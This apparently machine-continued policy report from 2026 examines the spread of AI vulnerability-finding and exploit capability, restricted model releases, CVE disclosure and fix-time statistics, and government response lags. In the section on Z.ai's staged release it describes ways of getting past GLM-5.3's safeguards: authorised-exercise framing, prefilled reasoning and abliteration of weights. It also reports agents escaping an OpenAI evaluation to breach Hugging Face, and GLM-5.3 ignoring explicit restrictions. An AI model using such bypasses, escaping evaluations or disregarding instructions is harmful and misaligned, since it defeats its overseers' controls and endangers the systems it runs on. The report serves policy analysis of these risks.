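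Chinese companies have also found ways around US limits on chip sales. Alibaba and ByteDance were training models with Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres in late 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The US government announced further restrictions in November 2026, NDTV reports. Distillation could weaken the new restrictions too, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from computing power that American companies have already paid for.

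The gap between American and Chinese developers is probably wider for finished models than for released ones. Lambert estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and considers this the main reason Chinese developers stay so close. If an American company spends three months testing a finished model and Z.ai spends almost none, a four-month lag between their releases means a lag of about seven months between the finished models. Keeping models internal for longer would also deprive followers of outputs to distil, but it would not slow the training they do in their own environments.

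Limits on distillation could slow followers somewhat. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation attempts by early April 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that unauthorised distillation is very hard to find among the huge number of legitimate requests. Followers would also keep the answers they had already collected and could distil any open-weight model on their own computers.

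The lag before open-weight models catch up would grow most directly if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by only two weeks. If it had kept them private, the best open-weight model in its own ExploitBench comparison would have been Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. That gap would have lasted only until another developer published a model as good as GLM-5.3. Chinese companies also have options besides publishing. In June, 360 Technology said it had developed its own version of Mythos, according to Axios.

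### What governments can influence

Governments can do little to limit the spread of cyber skill that comes with better coding, short of slowing the development of coding models. Harnesses are just as hard to control, because anyone can copy open-source software and Provos's design is public. Falling prices come from competition and more efficient models, which governments generally want.

The US government has more influence over what its own companies sell. It can restrict chip sales, although these restrictions work slowly and companies can get around them by using data centres abroad. It could also restrict sales of training environments to Chinese developers. That might be easier to enforce than a ban on distillation, because the sellers are identifiable American companies, but it would achieve little if Chinese companies can build equally good environments themselves.

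A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would require assessments of distillation attacks, create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. These measures could discourage distillation. But if distillation is only one factor among several, they would probably delay Chinese models less than the September advisory implies.

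China's government is best placed to decide whether the strongest Chinese models stay open, because it can give orders to the companies that make them. It has so far encouraged both open models and distillation. When US officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

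## Restricted release and the head start it gives defenders

A developer can decide who uses its model first, but it cannot stop other companies from building an equally capable one. How many flaws defenders can repair with early access depends on which of them get it and how long their head start lasts.

### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building exploits as one of the main reasons. In Anthropic's internal tests, the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack.

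Project Glasswing, the scheme for selected partners, began with eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Partners could search their own code and open-source code for vulnerabilities. Once the $100 million in free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

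In early June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also keeps all traffic to both versions for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

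In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. Outside testers tried in a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak (a technique that gets round the safeguards for almost any request), though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them.

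This arrangement lets Anthropic sell the model's general abilities without giving everyone its cyber skills, but it also denies those skills to defenders outside the scheme. Their security questions go to Opus 4.8, which is much weaker at building exploits. Anthropic suspended both versions for all users for a time after the US government's order of 12 June.

### OpenAI's trusted access and its August pause

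In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach "High" cyber capability on its Preparedness Framework, the scale it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. Its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI was then preparing a programme for qualifying users, which became Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme lets vetted security professionals use models that refuse fewer of their requests.

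By 23 June 2026, OpenAI had made one of its security models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. The updated model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). From then on, at least two companies, each with its own admission rules, controlled access to cyber capabilities at this level.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, its next family of models, because of possible "Critical" cyber capability. This level, one above High, includes developing zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems without human help. A pause delays the capability, but it gives outside defenders no new tool to prepare with, and the delay ends early if a competitor develops it first. The pause probably delayed GPT-6 Astra by weeks at most, since AISI was publishing tests of that model by 28 September.

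### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reports that during that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai promised to widen access through a "consistent and responsible process", wording that Baptista and Chen of Reuters compare to Anthropic's. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told them that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

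Z.ai also added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring, so only the training goes with the model. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the method. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes the methods:

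- The model refused a plainly malicious request. When the researchers presented it as an authorised security exercise, the model went along with it 64% of the time.
- When they wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it, the figure rose to 92%.
- After "abliteration", which alters the weights to weaken refusals, the model complied every time. Its general scientific ability stayed roughly the same.

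Other developers published versions altered in this way within days of the release, so the safeguards did little to extend the short head start that the two weeks gave Z.ai's partners.

### How long the head start lasted

If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the preparation window for that skill was 143 days, or about 4.7 months. That counts from the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview to 28 August, two weeks after 14 August. The time each group of defenders had depended on when it got access.

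| Group | Access from | Head start before 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with early access | several weeks before 7 April | more than 143 days |
| Other initial Glasswing partners | 7 April | 143 days |
| About 150 organisations added in June | 2 June at the earliest | at most 87 days |
| Members admitted under Anthropic's October programme | 6 October at the earliest | none; at least 39 days too late |

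The second-to-last group comes from Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Even 143 days is short compared with the time repairs take. Suppose one of the initial partners finds a flaw in someone else's library on 7 May, and the maintainers use the usual 90 days to fix it. The fix comes out on 5 August, which leaves users 23 days to install it before the weights are public. If an organisation that joined on 2 June reports a flaw on its first day, the 90 days end on 31 August, after the weights are released. Partners that search their own code can move faster because they don't have to wait for another team to write the fix.

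The calculation also assumes that attackers had no other way to get similar help. GPT-5.5 was available to the public from April, and it performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview on some of AISI's tests. An attacker who could get round OpenAI's safeguards might have had much of the same ability months before August. The head start was therefore shorter than 143 days for any task that GPT-5.5 could do well enough.

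### What the exploit comparison establishes

The claim that GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in August depends mostly on one experiment, in which Anthropic ran both models on ExploitBench's 41 Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%).

If all the attempts were independent, the difference could plausibly range from a six-percentage-point lead for Mythos Preview to a three-point lead for GLM-5.3. A six-point gap would be substantial, since GLM-5.3 would then succeed only a little more than half as often. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because 410 attempts at 41 flaws suggests ten at each. A model that can exploit a flaw once can often do it again, so fifty successes could come from a few easy flaws or from many different ones.

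ExploitBench can show differences between models. Many of the tests on which GPT-5.5 first looked equal to Mythos Preview were nearly too easy for both, and Epoch AI found a clear gap once it added harder tests, including ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 also scored much lower than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, so the near tie in August reflects real progress.

However, the result applies to a narrow skill, and ExploitBench does not test discovery. Chrome also runs web pages in a restricted process, and an attacker usually needs a further flaw to escape from it. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, so its training data may have included more public discussion of these flaws. GLM-5.3 matched an April model but still trailed the closed models of August. Mythos Preview's 14% corresponds to fewer than six of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models had reached an average of 20 by July, although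 the two set-ups may differ.

Kumari reports that Anthropic also ran tests beyond Chrome's engine. On an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of those tasks. In another test, researchers had GLM-5.3 look for unknown flaws in a browser. In about a day, with less than an hour of human attention, it found several and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, received public information about two known flaws and combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

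These demonstrations show that GLM-5.3 can find flaws as well as exploit them, but not how reliably. A few successes by Anthropic's own specialists are little evidence of how often the model would fail for someone else. GLM-5.3 is more clearly weak at long attacks. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

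By late August, open-weight models had probably come close to Mythos Preview at exploiting known browser flaws. There is no comparable evidence that they had caught up at finding flaws in well-audited code, so defenders' head start in that skill may have lasted longer than 143 days.

### Whether a few months are worth having

AISI treats the gap before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), published the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, the software developer Simon Willison similarly accepted the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. The best evidence for this view is that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in under two months.

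Lbath and colleagues are more sceptical, concluding that restricting frontier models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only" and that defenders should assume attackers already have them. They also graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. They rated the evidence for access controls on models as weak, because companies have introduced identity checks but nobody has measured whether these reduce misuse.

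The two positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic said in April that such capabilities would soon spread, and the preparation time AISI describes is a delay of months. Lbath and colleagues themselves advise organisations with early access to search their most exposed code first, which would make little sense if the early months had no value. The two sides disagree more about what to rely on. The delay protects defenders if they install the fixes before the weights are public. Otherwise, attackers can also look for the many flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. By November, maintainers had fixed only a minority of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

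GLM-5.3 also makes the patch gap more dangerous. Lbath and colleagues cite Epoch AI research in which the model developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out.

### Defenders outside the programmes

Critics object that restricted access favours large companies. A hospital, a small software firm or a volunteer maintainer is less likely than Microsoft to become a partner, and probably has fewer security staff. Anthropic responds that partners also search open-source software, so their fixes protect everyone who uses it. It has also invited open-source maintainers to apply for access. These measures help protect widely shared code, but they do little for a small company's own programs, which no partner will examine.

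The objection matters less if ordinary tools are good enough for small defenders. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, which are often expensive and hard to access. If so, attackers could find those bugs too, and restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less of an advantage.

Once a comparable open-weight model is available, restricting a closed model still keeps out honest defenders but no longer denies attackers much. Attackers can use GLM-5.3, for example, without applying for access. Restrictions still make sense for newer models that are clearly stronger.

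### The argument over open weights

Supporters of open weights cite Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 while dealing with the July breach by agents that had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation. A company responding to a break-in may not have time to apply for special access. It may also want to examine stolen credentials and attack code without sending them to an outside service, whose classifiers could mistake the investigation for an attack. Running an open-weight model on its own servers avoids these problems.

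GLM-5.3 is also cheaper to use than Claude Opus 5. On the Intelligence Index, a set of general tests from the company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task and Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The licence is no obstacle for small users either because, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it requires a review by Z.ai only above a threshold of 10 billion, which no European company of normal size would reach.

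Opponents answer that the same freedoms help attackers and that nobody can recall released weights, so an open-weight developer has to judge the risks correctly before release.

Open-weight models can also create risks for the defenders who use them. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory in Irregular's tests after being explicitly told not to. A model that ignores restrictions is a poor choice for work inside a company's live systems, especially if it is also good at breaking into them. Irregular advises organisations to test how well GLM-5.3 obeys restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy.

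The Hugging Face case strongly supports making capable models available quickly in an emergency, but a closed developer could also do this by approving some organisations in advance. It supports publishing every new model's weights immediately less strongly. GLM-5.3 can build exploits, but nobody has shown an open-weight model patching real software unattended, so immediate release probably helps attackers more than defenders for now. A longer version of Z.ai's delay would keep most of the benefits of open weights and give maintainers time to fix the vulnerabilities that early users find. It would work only if no other developer published an equally capable model during the delay.

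Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and wants developers to add safeguards to models with advanced cyber skills. It does not ask for a ban on open weights. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from limits on open ones, which is a reason to check its claims. CAISI separately found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports Anthropic's main claim.

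### Access since June

Glasswing grew from roughly 50 partners in April to about 200 organisations in June. Anthropic originally presented its Cyber Verification Program as a way for security professionals to apply for relief when safeguards blocked legitimate work. On 6 October it launched an expanded version with three access tiers, so that security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. Every tier gives access to Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with classifiers that block less. Glasswing partners move to the Specialized Access tier.

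Anthropic intends to add new models to the programme as they come out, so verified defenders could get a head start with each one. Glasswing partners had a head start only with Mythos Preview.

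## What vulnerability records show about disclosures, fixes and attacks

If AI's ability to find flaws has spread as quickly as the tests suggest, it should have left traces in public records. Lbath and colleagues, who mapped when it spread, also looked for these traces in more than 300,000 CVE records published since 2018, in suppliers' advisories and in lists of flaws that attackers have used. They found a surge of disclosures in 2026 but almost no change in how quickly suppliers fix flaws or attackers use them.

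### More disclosures, and more severe ones

From January to October 2026, the CVE list gained 89,749 records, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records increased for every type of flaw, but two thirds of the increase came from six of the organisations that issue records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft.

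The share of records rated critical or high (a score of at least 7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale) rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. Some organisations score more harshly than others, so a change in who issues the records could cause such a rise. To account for this, Lbath and colleagues recalculated the 2026 share with the 2025 mix of issuers and got 57%. By the same method, the share was 38% in 2023 and 42% in 2024, so it was already rising by about four percentage points a year before the surge.

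Severe flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often each month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. The increase mostly reflects the larger number of records, since old flaws' share of records with a known age rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The flaw's age is known for most Linux kernel records but only 2% to 3% of the others.

The people finding flaws have changed too. Records from the first ten months of 2026 credit 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Of the credits, 70% went to finders who had not been named in any earlier record, a share that had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Cheap AI tools are a more likely explanation for the increase in newcomers than experienced researchers using new names. Some may have done that, but it is hard to see why the practice would suddenly have become so common.

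Not every count shows a surge. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 21,667 disclosures for the first half of 2026, only 8% more than in the previous period. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026), reports that CVE records grew by 45% over the previous six months, and its figures imply a total of about 35,000. Flashpoint compiles its own collection, so it is evidently counting something different. Both analyses stop in June, and if VulnCheck's total is right, well over half of the 89,749 records came in the following four months.

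### How much of the surge is due to AI

In the first ten months of 2026, 2,290 records list an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in 2025. These make up only 2.4% to 2.8% of records in each quarter, and their growth accounts for about 4% of the total increase in records.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because Lbath and colleagues could count a record only if its credits, or a list from an AI developer or security company, named the AI system or its operator. More than half of the 2026 records name no finder, and the rest usually name a person or company but not the tools they used. If a researcher finds a flaw with Claude and reports it under their own name, the record doesn't show that AI was involved.

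However, the whole remainder can't be attributed to AI. VulnCheck, one of the six issuers behind most of the increase, says it deliberately expanded its issuing of CVE records in the first half of 2026. Such an expansion can add flaws that previously had no identifier to the list, even if no one is finding more flaws.

The best evidence for a large AI effect comes from suppliers' records about their own software. The number of these records rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while records from third parties such as bug bounty programmes rose only 1.6-fold. From 2019 to 2025, suppliers' records had grown by at most 1.3-fold a year. Suppliers always had access to their own code, so they must have become much better at searching it. For Firefox, the improvement clearly came from AI. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148,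 and a search with an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150.

There is little sign yet that the surge will end once AI has searched all the existing code, as some practitioners expect. Each stronger model seems to find flaws that the last one missed. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that Mozilla had already run several generations of models over Firefox when OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model restricted to a few security specialists, to find 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated critical.

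### Fix times and unfixed reports

The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings on to suppliers and gives the suppliers 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that suppliers are keeping up. Before the latest quarter, the median was always just below the deadline, so suppliers probably time their fixes to the deadline. A supplier could be far busier than before and still release a fix on day 110. The median also leaves out unfixed flaws. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, the highest in the series, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

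Chrome's record is more encouraging. Its median time for reports from outsiders was 50 days in 2020–2023 and 36–45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16–26 days.

Whether a flaw gets fixed at all depends heavily on how the report arrives. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send maintainers a few selected reports with programmes that send them in bulk:

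| How reports arrive | Programme | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Selected | Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Selected | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
| Selected | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| In bulk | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
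| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Bulk reports had low fix rates before language models. Syzbot, which reports Linux kernel bugs found by fuzzing, had a fix rate of 26% from 2019 to 2023. The programmes also differ in the severity, validity and age of their reports, so the table does not prove that sending fewer reports would raise the fix rate.

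The largest of these backlogs consists of flaws reported by Anthropic, which publishes the figures on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026). By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, or 12%. By 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures quoted in a message on Openwall (2026), an archive of security mailing lists. The patched share doubled between May and November, but the number of unpatched flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

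Part of the backlog is simply new, because maintainers have had little time to deal with recent reports. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those would still have been open more than five months later, well past the customary 90 days. (The May total may be slightly too high. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.)

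Open-source maintainers used to have a good reason to ignore AI-generated vulnerability reports, because many were wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that a few months earlier, such reports were known mainly as "unwanted slop" that was easy to produce but slow to refute. About 5% of the reports that curl received in 2025 were valid. By October 2026, maintainers of the encryption library wolfSSL were confirming 97% of the reports they received. Security firms have also checked the Anthropic reports with the 25% fix rate, so most of the unfixed ones describe real flaws. According to the policy group Aspen Digital, several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they cannot design fixes fast enough.

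A fix protects only those who install it, and installation may be getting slower. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw known to be under attack has risen from 32 to 43 days. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully resolved only 26% of such flaws in 2025.

### Two ways to measure the time to attack

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its entry in this catalogue, for flaws that CISA listed within 90 days. The yearly median stayed between 2 and 5 days from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries appeared on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend. The median time from the CVE record to public exploit code was longer in 2026, at 5 days, than in 2020 to 2025, when it was 1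 or 2 days.

Figures from Mandiant, Google's security firm, are much more alarming. Attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch to exploit a vulnerability in 2018–19, but only 5 days by 2023. The average for 2025 was an estimated −7 days, which *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes as routine exploitation before a patch exists.

These figures can both be right, because they measure different things:

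| Source | Start | End | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing within 90 days | Median | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Mean | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | Known exploitation | Median | 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Zero Day Clock, in Aspen Digital | Public disclosure | Exploitation | Mean | Less than one day in 2026 |

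Mandiant's average is a mean, so a few zero-days that attackers use secretly for months can pull it below zero even if the typical flaw comes under attack no sooner than before. For example, if attackers use nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth 88 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days but the median is 2.

The two measures also end at different points. CISA lists a flaw when it has reliable evidence of an attack, which may be long after the attack happened. Mandiant tries to date the attack, so its measure is closer to what defenders want to know. However, most of the fall in Mandiant's series happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

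In VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws, which is broader than CISA's, the median time from record to known exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days. This suggests that attackers are getting faster, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of the record also fell, from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) puts the 2024 share at 23.6%, so 2025 looks like the exception.

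A median of 2 to 5 days also has little room to fall, so the number of flaws that attackers use would be a better sign of change. Garrity found that attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with the two previous years. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws grew by 10% over the previous six months, far less than the 45% growth in CVE records. The security company Rapid7 (2026) did find that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025, but that was before most of the AI developments that might explain the rise.

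Attackers do not seem to exploit flaws found with AI more often than other flaws. They had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that Garrity could identify, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the rate for all flaws. But the sample consists mostly of flaws that someone reported, so it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

### Exploits built from public fixes

A laboratory result from October 2026 suggests that attacks could become much faster. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could use public fixes to attack Firefox during the patch gap, before users had received those fixes. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have used them to steal files, saved passwords and login cookies just by getting a user to open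 a malicious page.

*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the six releases were all those current between 17 September and 26 October. GLM-5.3 used only public information and worked without help after its first instruction. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that each exploit took 12 to 48 hours. Anthropic had reported a similar result in June for Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches, and by October anyone could download a model that could do similar work.

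Six successes out of six slightly overstate the result, because the attempts were not independent. Every exploit also used the same undisclosed flaw, which the model found afresh each time and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 on 27 October. If Mozilla had fixed it earlier, GLM-5.3 might have failed on all six. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on a similar attack on Chrome without success. This suggests that the $1,000 cost is specific to Firefox as it was that autumn, though stronger models may still succeed against Chrome.

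Mozilla responded on 29 October. It plans to stagger fixes for different layers of Firefox's defences, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the next (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*).

### Why attack times have stayed steady

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady attack times and conclude that the records are not yet enough to distinguish between them. One is that defenders are handling more findings, and more severe ones, at the same pace as before. Chrome's faster fixes, Mozilla's 271 repairs and the growth in suppliers' own records support this explanation.

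The other explanation is that attackers do not yet use AI at scale, or use it in ways that the catalogues don't record. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) found that AI-enabled attacks became more visible in the first half of 2026 but remained "mostly additive" to established methods. Some attackers have clearly started using AI. Aspen Digital describes a zero-day exploit that Google stopped in May and believes an attacker developed with AI. In July, the security company Sysdig reported ransomware run by an AI agent that rewrote its own failing exploit code in 31 seconds. But Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

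Attackers' slow adoption of AI tools seems the better explanation for steady attack times. Prompt fixes by suppliers would not alone keep those times steady, because every published fix reveals a flaw that attackers can use against people who have not updated. If those people install fixes no faster than before, attackers with good AI tools should be able to reach more of them, sooner. This has not happened, which suggests a limit on the attackers' side.

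The limit may not last. Lbath and colleagues used attack data on flaws published up to mid-July 2026, before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. They follow each record for at least 104 days before including it, so a flaw published on 1 September could not enter the same measure until mid-December.

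## How to measure the speed of a government's response

Figures on attacks arrive months late, so governments had to decide what to do about Mythos Preview before they could know whether it had any effect on them. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the British minister Liz Kendall warned business leaders in an open letter on 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic's announcement. She wrote that AI models could now do work that once required rare expertise. AISI had tested the model by then, but the National Cyber Security Centre was still working on guidance and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was not yet law. Whether Britain responded within eight days therefore depends on whether a warning and a test count as a response, or only guidance and legislation.

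### Stages of response

The question "how fast did regulators respond?" therefore has no answer until someone names a stage. Nine stages cover most cases:

| Stage | What dates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Publication | British ministers' letter, 15 April 2026 |
| Official test | Publication of results | AISI's test of Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Guidance | Publication of the advice | National Cyber Security Centre advice, unfinished on 15 April 2026 |
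| Emergency restriction | The order | US Commerce Department order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 |
| Voluntary agreement | Signature | White House Accord with AI companies, 29 September 2026 |
| Bill | Introduction in the legislature | European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act, April 2021 |
| Law passed | Final approval | California's data breach law, 2002 |
| Law in force | First day the duties apply | The same law, 2003 |
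| First enforcement | First penalty or prosecution | Operation Sundevil, a US crackdown on hackers, 1990 |

Each stage needs its own date because governments can skip stages or take them in a different order. The US, for example, restricted one company's models before it signed a voluntary agreement with several. The average lag from Mythos Preview to the letter, the order and the Accord is 83 days, which does not represent the lag for any of the three.

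Even for a single law, the measured lag depends on which stage counts as the response. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts 610 days, or 20 months, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the day the EU AI Act entered into force. The Act does not generally apply until 2 August 2026, 44 months after the launch. Its main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another (Liu 2026, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*), which is 60 and 68 months after the launch. If the bill counts as the response, the lag is negative, because the Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out.

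Liu, who writes about robots, sets a stricter standard. A response ends the lag only if it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. By this standard, the British letter was not a response, the US order was, and the Accord is a doubtful case because its commitments are voluntary. This is a good test of binding action, but the other stages matter too, because a warning that gets companies to install patches sooner may protect more people than a rule nobody enforces.

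### Which event starts the clock

The White House Accord came 175 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about 15 months after XBOW's results in June 2025. The count could also reasonably start from Big Sleep's SQLite find, or from October 2025, by which time Lbath and colleagues think agents could discover, validate and patch vulnerabilities unattended. Where a trigger has no exact day, the table counts in calendar months.

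| Trigger | British letter | US order | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep's SQLite flaw, October 2024 | 18 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| XBOW's results, June 2025 | 10 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| All three tasks without human help, October 2025 | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 8 days | 66 days | 175 days |
| Escape of OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | 3 months earlier | 1 month earlier | 2 months |

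Counting from XBOW measures how long the capability existed before a government acted, while counting from Mythos Preview measures how quickly officials reacted to widely known news. The letter and the order came before the July escape, so they cannot be responses to it. Even when an action follows a trigger, the trigger may not have caused it. Kendall's letter is clearly linked to Mythos because it referred to AISI's findings on the model. Other actions need similar evidence to be linked to a trigger.

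Part of a long lag may be time when officials did not know what had happened. Liu separates this from the time they took to act:

response lag = time until the change is reliably visible + time from that signal to a substantive response

If Mythos Preview was the signal, governments took about nine of the Accord's 15 months to notice the problem and six to act on it. This split is probably too generous to them, because the British government had published AISI's eight-month doubling time in December 2025, and officials in Washington could have read it too.

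The intervals between the actions do not depend on which event is chosen as the trigger. The US order came 77 days before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, and the Accord came 32 days after that release, or 109 days after the order.

### Actions that have not happened yet

Leaving out governments that have not yet acted makes the response look faster than it is, because those governments are the slow ones. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the final lag is unknown but must be longer than the time already passed. If a government has passed no law by 5 December 2026, its lag from Mythos Preview is recorded as "more than 242 days" rather than left blank.

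US breach notification laws, which require companies to tell people about stolen data, show how much researchers can understate the lag if they measure it before every government has acted. California enacted the first in 2002, and it took effect in 2003 (Dempsey, *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*). *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) lists the year of each law for every state and the District of Columbia. At the end of 2009, 42 of the other 50 jurisdictions had a law, and their average lag behind California was 3.5 years, with a median of 3. The remaining eight took between 8 and 15 years, which raised the average for all 50 to 4.8 years and the median to 4.

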